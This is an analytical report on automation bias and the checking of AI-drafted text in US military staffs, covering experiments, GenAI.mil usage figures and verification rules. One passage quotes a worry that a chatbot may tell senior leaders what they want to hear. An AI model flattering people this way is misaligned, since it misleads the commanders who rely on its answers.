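When nobody knows the answer to a question, the most useful response is to say so. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do this when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always allowed people to decline to answer. They chose questions that their model would nearly always get wrong.

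Participants in the first experiment declined 36 percent of the time without AI and 6 percent of the time when they could ask it. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. In a later experiment, average confidence rose from about 30 without AI to 76 with it, while correct answers fell from 28 to 10 percent.

Financial incentives helped a little in the third study in the series. Some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question. Among those with access to AI, the share of declined questions rose from 2 to 8 percent and the share of correct answers from 11 to 16 percent. People facing the same stakes without AI declined 41 percent of the time. Unrequested advice, like the AI summaries above search results, had much the same effect as advice people requested.

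The fall in accuracy is weak evidence about AI in general, because the researchers picked questions that the AI would get wrong. That choice matters less for the fall in "I don't know" answers. An analyst who would have left a ford's depth blank may fill it in just because an assistant has supplied a number.

### Wording, explanations and links

Many people suspect that fluent prose makes automation bias worse. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because the assessments sound authoritative. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no direct test of the idea among the medical studies it reviewed.

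In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions with answers from a fictitious assistant. They varied whether the answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation and whether it included links to sources. Explanations led people to rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself, but a good editor or a second pass through the assistant can remove such contradictions before anyone else reads the text.

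Both explanations and links made people more confident and less inclined to ask a follow-up question. Kim and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which participants rarely clicked on links. Some ways of expressing uncertainty helped people judge when to rely on a model, and others did not.

An explanation can give experts something to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases. Some worked alone, and the others had GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong,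 radiologists followed about 30 percent of the step-by-step advice and 31 percent of the advice with little or no explanation. Those given five diagnoses followed a wrong first choice 80 percent of the time.

GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so the radiologists weren't judging the same errors. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the model was right in all formats or wrong in all of them, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. The result for lists still matters to a headquarters, because an officer who asks an assistant for five reasons why trucks are leaving a town, or for five courses of action, gets the same kind of list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options look complete, which discourages people from thinking of a sixth.

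### Time pressure

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. They did half of the images under a time limit. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but in about 7 percent of cases it led them to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one.

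Time pressure did not make this happen more often, though with 28 participants the study could easily have missed a modest increase. Time pressure did make the experts rely more heavily on the AI, so their errors were larger. Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less.

Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study that found more reliance on automation under time pressure and another that found less. Marcoccia and colleagues describe experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026) in which people who consulted a faulty AI became less accurate and more confident, and time pressure did not remove the effect.

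All of these experiments limit the time people have to make a single judgement. A staff with an order due at 0400 has to decide whether to open the survey at all, and a time limit on reading images does not measure how often officers skip that step.

### When errors are rare

If people become less careful as a model improves, some of the benefit disappears, as with the hypothetical reviewer whose catch rate fell from 60 to 20 percent. The best evidence that people do become less careful comes from older automation. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. This finding supports the direction of the effect but doesn't establish its size, and an aid whose accuracy varies is not quite the same as one that errs more often.

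The newer experiments don't show how well people catch rare errors, because the advice in them was wrong so often. The error rate was about 50 percent in the aircraft test and in the flawed half of the Pakistani trial, 30 percent in the main part of the mammogram study, and nearly 100 percent in the film questions. A participant who notices one mistake has reason to look for more, whereas an officer may read a good model's drafts for a week without finding any. If people do pay less attention when errors are rare, these experiments overstate how well they would catch errors in daily work.

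### From one reader to a staff

Nearly all of these participants worked alone and gave quick answers to separate questions. A staff has days at best, but several of its members read each document, and they can telephone the engineers. The experiments closest to that kind of reading involve no AI. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes three trials in which journals sent reviewers a scientific manuscript with planted flaws.

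In the first study, 221 reviewers found an average of two flaws out of eight, and 16 percent found none. In the second, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68 percent did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In the third, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors out of nine before any training, and short training helped only modestly. The reviewers were working in a professional capacity, yet they caught between a quarter and a third of the errors. However, flaws in a study's method are probably harder to find than a wrong name for a military unit, and the reviewers could not inspect the original data.

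People may also be less likely to adopt a model's errors if they form their own judgement before seeing its answer. Participants in the aircraft and pathology experiments did this, and fairly few abandoned a correct answer. The mammogram readers saw the AI's suggestion as they worked, and many more went wrong. The tasks differ too much to attribute this to the order alone, but an officer reviewing a draft is in a similar position to the mammogram readers, because the model's answer is already on the page. However, Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which doctors gained little from computer suggestions that arrived after they had settled on a hypothesis.

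Having a named officer sign the text might make people more careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, and even ten cents a question had some effect on the film quizzes. An officer whose career is at stake has a stronger incentive, but a more careful commander would still not know which of forty statements to check.

Participants in nearly all of the AI experiments also knew, or believed, that the advice came from a machine. The cadets could consider how well it had been tested, and experts could apply any distrust they had of machine advice. When an analyst pastes a model's paragraph into a standard report, the next reader takes it for a colleague's work and has no reason to ask how well the model was tested or to distrust the text as machine-written.

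## Usage figures, user accounts and surveys

How often a commander receives unverified AI-written text depends on how many people write with chat assistants, which documents they use them for and how carefully they check the results. The Pentagon has published a good deal about how many people use its platform, GenAI.mil, but little about how many of their drafts anyone checks.

### From NIPRGPT to GenAI.mil

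Some military staffs had AI assistants well before GenAI.mil. In August 2023 the Pentagon set up a task force to explore the uses and risks of generative AI. The services then used separate tools, such as NIPRGPT, CamoGPT and AskSage. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that, according to James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began in January 2025. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gives the same figure for December 2025, so at least one of them is using it loosely. The figure probably also excludes many people who used public chatbots for their paperwork.

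GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. People who logged in that morning saw a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI". DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) quotes a senior Army official whose office at first wondered if someone had hacked its computers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote to the whole workforce that day, telling people to make AI part of their work "every single day".

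Five of the six armed services adopted GenAI.mil as their main AI platform within two months, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* (2026). The Navy made it mandatory, the Marine Corps announced it in a force-wide message, and the Air Force began closing NIPRGPT. The Coast Guard is developing its own tool. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on 31 August 2026. Anthropic's Claude is not on the platform because of a dispute over contract terms.

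GenAI.mil handles sensitive but unclassified information. Mazol said in September that the department would also put the leading commercial models on its secret and top secret networks. The published user counts therefore presumably leave out people who use assistants on classified systems, as the analyst in the Chinese ship case probably did.

### What the user counts measure

GenAI.mil had 1.1 million unique users by 2 February 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that it had over 1.2 million (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*). By the beginning of July it had almost 1.7 million, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. Mazol put the total at 1.7 million in September, or 57 percent of a workforce of 3 million.

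A unique user is anyone who has used the platform at least once, so someone who only tried it in December because of the pop-up counts the same as someone who drafts orders with it every morning. The total also doesn't show whether people used it for job descriptions or intelligence reports, or whether they checked the drafts against their sources before sending them.

Officials have made conflicting claims about how often people use GenAI.mil. In DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), Michael said in June that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day". The press repeated this. For example, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) called them daily users. In September, Harper quoted Mazol's much lower estimate that about half a million people were using it "pretty much every day". OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to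 GenAI.mil* (2026) described the platform in February as "used by 3 million" personnel, which is roughly the number who have access.

The volume of use supports Mazol's estimate. In late May, CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts since GenAI.mil's launch. That is about 44 prompts per user in five and a half months, or half a million prompts per working day across the department. Use was growing, so the daily rate in June was probably higher, but it would have had to triple for 1.5 million people to send one prompt each per day. Half a million daily users is possible, though Mazol offered the number as an impression ("I would say").

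The most recent figures, from September, are also hard to reconcile. Two days after Mazol gave a total for the platform's whole history, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a larger number for a single week. Mazol may have been quoting July's total, and the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok could have attracted several hundred thousand new people since then. Or the two officials may have counted different things, such as people and visits.

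Counts of agents vary even more. On GenAI.mil, agents are mostly chatbots that a user has customised with instructions and documents. A senior official put the number at 100,000 in April, Stanley put it at over 60,000 in May, and CDAO (2026), a release from Stanley's office, put it at "hundreds of thousands" in June. Some of these figures may be for agents created and others for agents used.

### What people write with it

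Most of the reported uses are routine. In December 2025 people told DefenseScoop that they or their colleagues were using the platform for awards, emails, memorandums, performance reviews and orders. A reservist had it draft 60-day training plans, which were acceptable but lacked proper doctrinal terms. An infantry corporal used it to write standard operating procedures for his company and was pleased that it covered points he hadn't thought of. He also warned that someone has to check the facts in whatever it writes. A mistake in a procedure can do more harm than one in an award citation, because a company can follow a faulty procedure for years.

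In *GenAI.mil* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, mentions evaluations, awards and counselling statements, and points out that leaders were cutting corners on these long before AI. His first award from an Army posting arrived two years late and had plainly been written for another officer, with the name changed.

In Michael's main example, which is more ambitious, an official who has to report to Congress every year loads the relevant papers into the platform, and a report that would have taken 200 hours of staff time takes five. He was imagining a typical user's reaction, so these figures are illustrative, not measured. But if such a report contained 200 factual statements, five hours would leave 90 seconds to check each one, even with no time spent writing. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, also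 includes Michael's complaint that few people read these reports, whose number rose from about 500 in 2000 to 1,400 in 2020. If he is right, many errors will do no harm, but Congress is also unlikely to catch them.

The Army has given a fuller account of AI use by its doctrine writers, the people at Fort Leavenworth who write the manuals on how the Army fights. They use models to simplify their prose, find historical examples in hundreds of texts and look for patterns across 10, 20 or 30 exercise reports at a time. They may keep little of what a model drafts. *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026), an Army press release, describes how Lt. Col. Scott McMahan and his colleagues gave a model some first thoughts, got three paragraphs back and used one sentence.

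In Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI*, McMahan said the most common hallucination the writers see is an invented source, such as a 1994 article by a Colonel Jones that doesn't exist. "I'm paid to check it," he said. The writers may see invented sources most often partly because these are the easiest errors to confirm. When Fan and colleagues gave models web search, claims that a real source didn't support were much more common than bad references.

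In another case, a model based a question for a doctrine test on an outdated manual. Stenson writes that this came to light only because the person preparing the test was an expert on the topic. The directorate's head, Richard Creed, says that humans will review every line a model produces, and that this works only if they "know their business". Task & Purpose notes that doctrine writers are not necessarily experts in each subject, so they take their wording to people who are. They have time for this because a manual usually takes years. A brigade staff has much less time and, in many cases, no expert to consult.

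Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) describes a use much closer to combat. In May Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations forces, testified to Congress about AI "bots" that his people had used during the Iran war. The bots turned top secret intelligence into secret versions within seconds, which made it easier to share with drone operators. Lowering a report's classification generally means removing whatever would reveal how an agency got the information, so the operators receive a claim without knowing where it came from and can't compare it with the original. If the bot drops a "possibly" along with the secret details, only someone with access to both versions can notice. The speed of the conversion suggests that nobody reads both closely.

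### What General Taylor said

The best-known military user of a chatbot is probably Major General William "Hank" Taylor. In October 2025, when he commanded the US Eighth Army in South Korea, a reporter at an Army convention asked him what questions he put to generative AI. According to U.S. Forces Korea's *Maj. Gen. William D. "Hank" Taylor AUSA Media Roundtable Transcript* (2025), he answered, "chat and I, really close lately". He said he had been working on "individual decision-making" and was "trying to build models to help all of us". This included "personal decisions, right, that affect not only me but my organization".

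The transcript does not support Futurism's headline, *Top US Army General Says He's Letting ChatGPT Make Military Decisions* (Wilkins). Taylor didn't name ChatGPT or describe a military decision, and he never said that a chatbot had decided anything. He seems to have been asking the chatbot how people make decisions, although his answer is too vague to rule out that its advice affected how he ran his command. Eighth Army later told The Blaze that he was "helping the Army explore how artificial intelligence can strengthen decision-making", which is no more specific.

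Taylor's reply to an earlier question got less attention but is more relevant to staff work. He said his forces regularly used AI for predictive analysis of supply and intelligence, and also mentioned "just being able to write our weekly reports". A higher headquarters often builds its own reports from such documents, so a wrong number in one can be repeated in reports further up the chain.

He also said that the South Korean organisations he works with every day were "doing their own excursions with AI", and that the allies share what they learn. He gave no numbers or examples. Park and colleagues' design for a planning system is further evidence of South Korean interest, but not of how many Korean officers draft with a chat assistant.

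### Complaints about training and tools

People who spoke to DefenseScoop, most of them anonymously, said that at launch users had a rule against uploading personal data but no comprehensive guide or formal training. One of them, a senior enlisted leader in an Air Force unit, refused to use the platform until the department told him which tasks it was for. Joint Base San Antonio directed newcomers to training on the platform's website.

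In May, Stanley reported that more than 30,000 people had received training, about one in forty users. A month later, Michael said that 50,000 had signed up and there was a waiting list. The Pentagon may not have counted everyone who worked through the online material, and some users had learned elsewhere. Even so, the department had probably not taught most of the people drafting with GenAI.mil by early summer when the tool's answers are likely to be wrong. The trial with trained doctors in Pakistan is a reason not to expect too much from such courses.

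A defence official told DefenseScoop that Gemini's answers drew on stored web pages by default, and that the average user wouldn't know to look for the setting that turns this off. The Pentagon had advertised this use of the web as making the platform reliable. The official called it "catastrophic for accuracy in any context", which is too strong, because web search greatly reduced invented references in Fan and colleagues' tests. But the older military tools answered from documents that a unit had chosen itself, which are a much better source than the web for a question about the brigade's own bridge survey.

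A defence official said people were "furious" because the model offered less capability than NIPRGPT had, while a senior Army official called it one of the best models the Army had received.

In *Improved but incomplete*, an opinion article in DefenseScoop, Silas Schaeffer, a contractor at the Joint Personnel Recovery Agency, describes a later version of the platform. He built an agent that wrote him a news brief every morning but couldn't email it to his team. The platform often failed to produce files when asked and could not make spreadsheets, so people copied its text out by hand. Users could share a snapshot of a chat, but only the person typing could see what the assistant wrote afterwards.

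These limits also make checking harder. Copying by hand introduces mistakes and tends to lose the source links. A reviewer who gets the snapshot can't see whether the drafter later asked the assistant to make the conclusion firmer. The version of ChatGPT that arrived in August has its own file and project features, which may have solved some of these problems.

### How fast to adopt it

Hegseth and Michael think the department should get people using AI now and refine the rules as it learns. According to DefenseScoop, Michael told an audience at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, that before GenAI.mil it was unclear where to find AI tools at work and what the rules were, "so we just blew through that". He said people already used chatbots in their private lives and needed only an approved one at work. This is a good argument on security grounds, because some troops had been doing administrative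 work on public chatbots, and a ban would probably have led more of them to do so.

Michael acknowledges the risk of errors but says that guardrails exist and that the rules for a web browser apply equally to AI. The comparison works for misuse, such as searching for forbidden material, but less well for false statements. A browser shows an officer a page that somebody else wrote, with an address at the top, whereas an assistant writes a new paragraph that the officer can sign.

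Graham quotes the Pentagon's top AI officer as responding to calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach." That argument is about keeping up with rival countries, and it has little bearing on whether an analyst should spend a few minutes checking the ship's manifest before sending a report.

Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said in May that troops "have to be very careful" about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force. Tyler Saltsman, an Army veteran whose company sells AI systems to the military, told DefenseScoop that adoption needed "discipline and transparency". Burke, the Small Wars Journal essayist, wants optional courses that earn junior soldiers promotion points. He worries most about senior leaders, because subordinates already tell them what they want to hear and a chatbot may do the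 same.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. According to Joint Base San Antonio, GenAI.mil reminds users to double-check everything. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Associated Press that the military approaches new technology more cautiously than the public often assumes, because commanders want their missions to succeed. Speaking about the shortage of computing power, Stanley said in September that the spread of AI into everything "scares me".

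Both camps also tend to see administrative work as the safe place to start. Bradley's senior enlisted adviser wants AI to handle administrative tasks so that special operations troops can focus on their missions. Michael said in June that GenAI.mil was for "the average employee" and that he wasn't talking about the warfighters in Central Command. The ship case is a problem for this view because putting a finding into the standard report format is clerical work, and if CNN's sources are right, armed personnel prepared to board a ship because of the result.

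The main disagreement is over whether people learn to check AI output by using the tools or need to learn first. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, people who knew a little about AI trusted it more than complete beginners did, which gives some support to the view that they need to learn first. If chat assistants have the same effect, a campaign that takes a million people from no experience to a little will make many of them less careful for a while. Keeping them away from the tools would only postpone this, so the practical question is whether they get the training during those first months.

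### What office workers report

Surveys of civilian office workers give some idea of when people check AI output. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 319 knowledge workers who used tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot at least once a week, and who gave 936 examples of how they used them. The main result, as summarised in THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025), was that people with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output, and people with more confidence in their own skills reported more.

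This is a correlation, so trust may make people careless, or people may trust the AI most on easy tasks that need little thought. The researchers came from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but the result does little to promote the product.

Microsoft Research also concludes, more reassuringly, that people may review output less critically when they see a task as low-stakes and more thoroughly when the stakes are higher. This makes sense if the drafter knows the stakes, but in staff work the drafter often doesn't. An analyst who writes one line about a ford for a routine report can't know that the commander will send the supply trucks across it two days later.

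A second survey, by Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, asked 1,150 full-time US desk workers in August and September 2025 about the AI-written work they receive. In *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (2025), they used the word workslop for AI-generated work that looks polished but has little substance. According to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025), the questions defined workslop without using the name. This was wise, because an insulting label would have encouraged respondents to complain.

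Forty percent of respondents said they had received such work in the previous month, and they estimated that it made up 15.4 percent of everything they received. The Decoder reports that most of it came from colleagues at the same level, while 18 percent went from staff to managers and 16 percent from managers to staff. BetterUp, the coaching company that ran the survey with Stanford University's Social Media Lab, says each case took an average of two hours to deal with.

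BetterUp has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a service that promises to turn investments in AI into better performance, and a BetterUp infographic presents the survey's findings and then the product. The infographic also gives a cost of $186 a month per employee and a total of $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. The monthly figure must apply only to the 40 percent of employees who had received workslop, because applying it to all 10,000 would give a total of more than $22 million a year.

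The 15.4 percent also depends on recipients' guesses about authorship, and they usually can't tell who or what wrote a document. Some of this work was probably just bad human writing, and some AI text was good enough that nobody suspected it. A clear and useful report with a false statement in it would not have counted as workslop. The survey therefore measures the drafts that annoyed their readers and misses the drafts that readers accept, which are the ones that endanger a headquarters.

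Surveys also measure checking poorly. People can say how often they open a source, but many will exaggerate, and someone who says "I always check" may mean they read the draft through once. They also can't report errors they didn't notice, and their confidence is a poor substitute for an error count, as the film quizzes by Marcoccia and colleagues showed. Burke cites a study by Anthropic in which many employees said they hide their use of AI at work, so even a question about who uses it will miss some people. To find out how many false statements get through, somebody has to compare finished documents with the evidence, as Cooke's inspectors did in Birmingham.

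## What official rules and professional standards require

Most US government rules on chat assistants require people to check what a model writes before they use it. Few specify what to check it against or require a record of the check. In its story on the Chinese ship, CNN reported that there is no single standard across the military and the intelligence agencies for verifying AI-generated information. A writer's duties therefore depend on who employs them and sometimes on which tool they use.

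### Army, Marine Corps and Interior Department rules

The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) tells users to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use". It stays in effect until the Army replaces or withdraws it. The Marine Corps set its rules for GenAI.mil in message 018/26, *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026). The Department of the Interior, a civilian department, has its own *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)*.

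| | Army | Marine Corps | Interior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 June 2024 | 21 January 2026 | 18 February 2026 |
| Whom it binds | Army headquarters and commands, the Army National Guard and the Army Reserve | Marines, civilians and contractors who use GenAI.mil | Employees, contractors and affiliates |
| Who is responsible for the content? | The user, for products and decisions made with AI help | The user, for any product | Users must use AI responsibly; no separate rule on who answers for a document |
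| Must someone check it? | Users "should" verify all output | Yes, before official use | Yes, before AI text goes into an official document |
| Against what? | Not stated | Not stated | Independent sources, as a best practice |
| Must the writer disclose AI use? | Documents "should" carry a label | Not in this message | Official content "should" carry a citation |
| Must anyone keep a record? | No rule for drafts | Not in this message | Recommended |

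In official writing, "should" usually marks a recommendation. An Army officer who leaves off the label has probably ignored advice, not disobeyed an order.

The Army's label applies to any document that a model helped to create "in whole or in part". Taken literally, this includes the field manual whose author used only one sentence from the three paragraphs a model wrote. If most documents carry the label, readers will stop noticing it, and it doesn't tell them which sentence came from the model. Interior asks for a citation only when AI generated or "significantly influenced" the content, and suggests a line giving the tool, month and year. This would lead to fewer labels, but a writer might reasonably decide that one sentence in a long report is not significant, and the false sentence about West Ham was only a small part of the Birmingham police report.

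Interior also warns employees that the public may be able to obtain their prompts and the model's answers under the Freedom of Information Act. It recommends keeping records of AI use for this reason. Such records would also help trace errors, although that isn't their stated purpose.

### What counts as verification

In message 018/26, the Marine Corps requires its people to verify AI output "in accordance with reference D". Reference D is a February 2025 message announcing the Corps' guidance on generative AI, so a Marine who wants to know how to check a draft procedure has to follow two references before reaching any instructions. Message 018/26 is also based on Navy Department guidance from September 2023 and interim Pentagon guidance from October 2023, both more than two years older than GenAI.mil.

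The Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform* is a guide for Marines that explains orders but is not itself an order. It calls for independent verification of "every fact, citation, and figure" before use, and its list of records to keep includes documentation of official products made with AI help. It also warns that Marines treat the platform's output as authoritative and that errors spread into official products.

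The word "independent" matters because people can understand "verify" in several ways. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an official article on the Air Force's Personnel Center website, presents the three assistants on GenAI.mil as a chance to get "a first, second and third opinion". An officer could ask ChatGPT whether Gemini's figure for the ford is right and honestly report having verified it, even though both models may make the same error and neither can inspect the ford.

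Interior's best practices include asking the model which references it used. This helps only if the employee then opens them.

The Department of Energy requires staff reviewing AI-written text to check its facts and logical coherence, assess whether it suits its purpose, and look for hallucinations, especially in content that influences decisions. This is better than just telling staff to review the text, because a reader can judge coherence from the draft alone but usually needs information from outside the draft to judge accuracy. Listing both checks makes it harder for staff to check only coherence and assume the facts are right.

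### Stricter rules for data

The military's rules are much more exact about what people may type into an AI assistant than about what they may do with the answer. The Marine message barred all personally identifiable information from GenAI.mil. A newer authorisation, which Semper Admin Portal dates to 29 November 2026, allows 36 categories of it, including Social Security numbers and religious preference. Classified information and protected health information remain prohibited. Submitting either is a security violation and leads to administrative or disciplinary action, but the guide mentions no penalty for passing on an unchecked figure.

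A practical reason for this difference is that a classified document normally carries a marking, while a false sentence does not. The marking lets a user tell in seconds whether the rule applies, and lets an investigator later establish whether the user broke it. A hurried officer therefore has a much stronger incentive to protect classified data than to check the AI's answer.

### Pentagon-wide rules

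The Pentagon's recent department-wide documents mostly concern acquiring and building AI. Its January 2026 strategy (Department of War, 2026) aims to give three million personnel leading models "at all classification levels" and requires monthly demonstrations of progress to the deputy secretary. The Navy Department then ordered all its commands to move to GenAI.mil by 30 April, according to CDO Magazine's *US Navy Mandates GenAI.mil for Enterprise CUI, IL5 AI Use* (2026).

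Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the Pentagon issued guidance to acquisition leaders in October to support President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral AI. Better models would help, but a purchasing rule applies before anyone has asked the model a question, so it can't establish whether a particular claim in the output is true, such as whether a bridge is still standing.

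The Pentagon has separate procedures for AI-assisted software development, which took effect on 8 September (Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Software is easier to regulate because a team can run a program before release to see whether it works. The equivalent test of an order would be to carry it out, which could put troops and equipment at risk.

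### What intelligence analysts must show

Intelligence analysts work under older and more demanding standards. The main one is Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. It requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, considering factors such as the age of the information and the possibility that an enemy planted it. Analysts must also separate what the sources report from their own assumptions and judgments, identify important gaps in the information, and assess plausible alternative explanations.

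ICD 203 also fixes the meaning of words for probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

An analyst's confidence is separate from likelihood because it concerns the strength of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment. To prevent confusion, analysts may not state both in the same sentence.

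In the ford example, the assistant answered that the crossing was "probably passable for trucks". In an intelligence product, "probably" means a 55 to 80 percent chance, but the assistant was only guessing. If the analyst keeps the word, readers will wrongly think someone estimated the chance. Dropping it, as the analyst did, is worse because it presents the guess as fact.

To follow ICD 203, the analyst in the ship case would have had to show what the manifest listed, present the nuclear finding as a judgment, and consider innocent explanations for the cargo. The directive covers the intelligence community as the law defines it. The analyst worked for a special operations headquarters, and public accounts don't make clear whether the directive applied there.

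A model can imitate most of what ICD 203 requires. On request, it will write a paragraph describing the sources, add "likely" in the right place and list two alternative explanations. The standards help readers who examine the sources, but a draft can have the right form without any analysis behind it.

Agencies must train analysts in these standards every year and regularly evaluate their finished products. ODNI also reviews products from across the agencies. These reviews can improve training and may expose repeated errors, but evaluators normally check a selection of reports after readers have received them, so an urgent report could lead to the boarding of a ship long before an evaluator sees it.

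### How to cite a chatbot

ODNI signed a more specific standard, ICS 206-01, on 2 December 2024. It covers the citation of public, commercial and open-source information, and replaced a 2017 version that was not public, according to Federal News Network. The new version also applies to AI tools. Under the standard, as Pangea Research explains it, analysts must treat such a tool as a source and give enough detail for readers to judge how far to trust it.

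Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a checklist for analysts, lists the tool's name, the model version and settings, the origin of the training data, and performance figures such as precision (the share of a system's findings that are correct) and recall (the share of what it should have found that it did find). Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces the standard's example for generative AI. The example names an imaginary platform, TalkXYZ, and includes the full prompt, for a report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic.

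Precision and recall suit software that finds tanks in satellite photographs, because testers can run it on photographs in which people have already marked the tanks. A chat assistant has no single equivalent measure, because its error rate depends heavily on the task. The Beijing example contains no performance figures. Analysts will also struggle to describe a commercial model's training data if its developer keeps the details private.

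The prompt is more useful because it shows whether the analyst asked what a ship was carrying or asked for evidence of a weapons programme, though entering it again may not produce the same answer. Pangea Research notes that when a rapidly changing source helped shape a product's conclusions, analysts must preserve a record of it for at least a year. A chatbot's answer seems to be such a source, so the exchange behind the ship report may still exist.

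ICS 206-01 also covers companies that resell or repackage other people's data. Analysts must identify the data's original owner or creator, where it is held and any changes made to it. If the same principle were applied to chat assistants, the ford report would cite the water survey as well as the assistant.

The standard applies to open-source products and, as MeriTalk reports, to products that combine several kinds of intelligence. It does not cover orders or logistics estimates, so a claim that is fully cited in an intelligence report can lose its citation when another section copies it into a plan.

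### Telling readers that AI was involved

ODNI's directive on AI, ICD 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers more than open sources. It requires agencies to tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for instance with a watermark. Intelligence personnel remain accountable for analysis and decisions based on AI, and must be able to challenge or reject its findings. Agencies must keep data traceable from a model's inputs to its outputs as far as practicable.

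The exceptions are broad. An agency can omit the notice if operational needs, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent it. Most of the directive does not apply to free public chatbots that agencies use unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. It also excludes a department's own AI tools if they run outside the intelligence networks and nobody uses them for intelligence. An analyst who uses a free chatbot may therefore have no duty under ICD 505 to tell readers about it, although ICS 206-01 could still require a citation.

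The ship report apparently had no such notice. Perhaps ICD 505 did not apply, an exception covered the report, or somebody ignored the requirement.

A proposal from within the intelligence community in June 2026 would have analysts separate a model's contributions from their own and describe the prompts they used. ICS 206-01 already requires much of this for open-source material. Under the proposal, agencies would also keep audit logs and review cases in which AI-derived judgments led to mistakes. The reviews would add more than the disclosures, because they could begin to show how often these mistakes occur and which checks failed. The proposal also recommends using several models to stop analysts from converging on the same answer, but models share some errors, which limits how much this can help.

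### Too few people to oversee the rules

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" programme in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October 2026. The programme is supposed to make the department's AI safe and trustworthy. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the programme's office had filled only three of its ten authorised positions as of February 2026. GenAI.mil already had 1.1 million users by then.

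The programme's coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which quotes the GAO report. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit. Staff from four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped solve. The Pentagon agreed to define the council's role and meeting schedule and to address the staff shortage.

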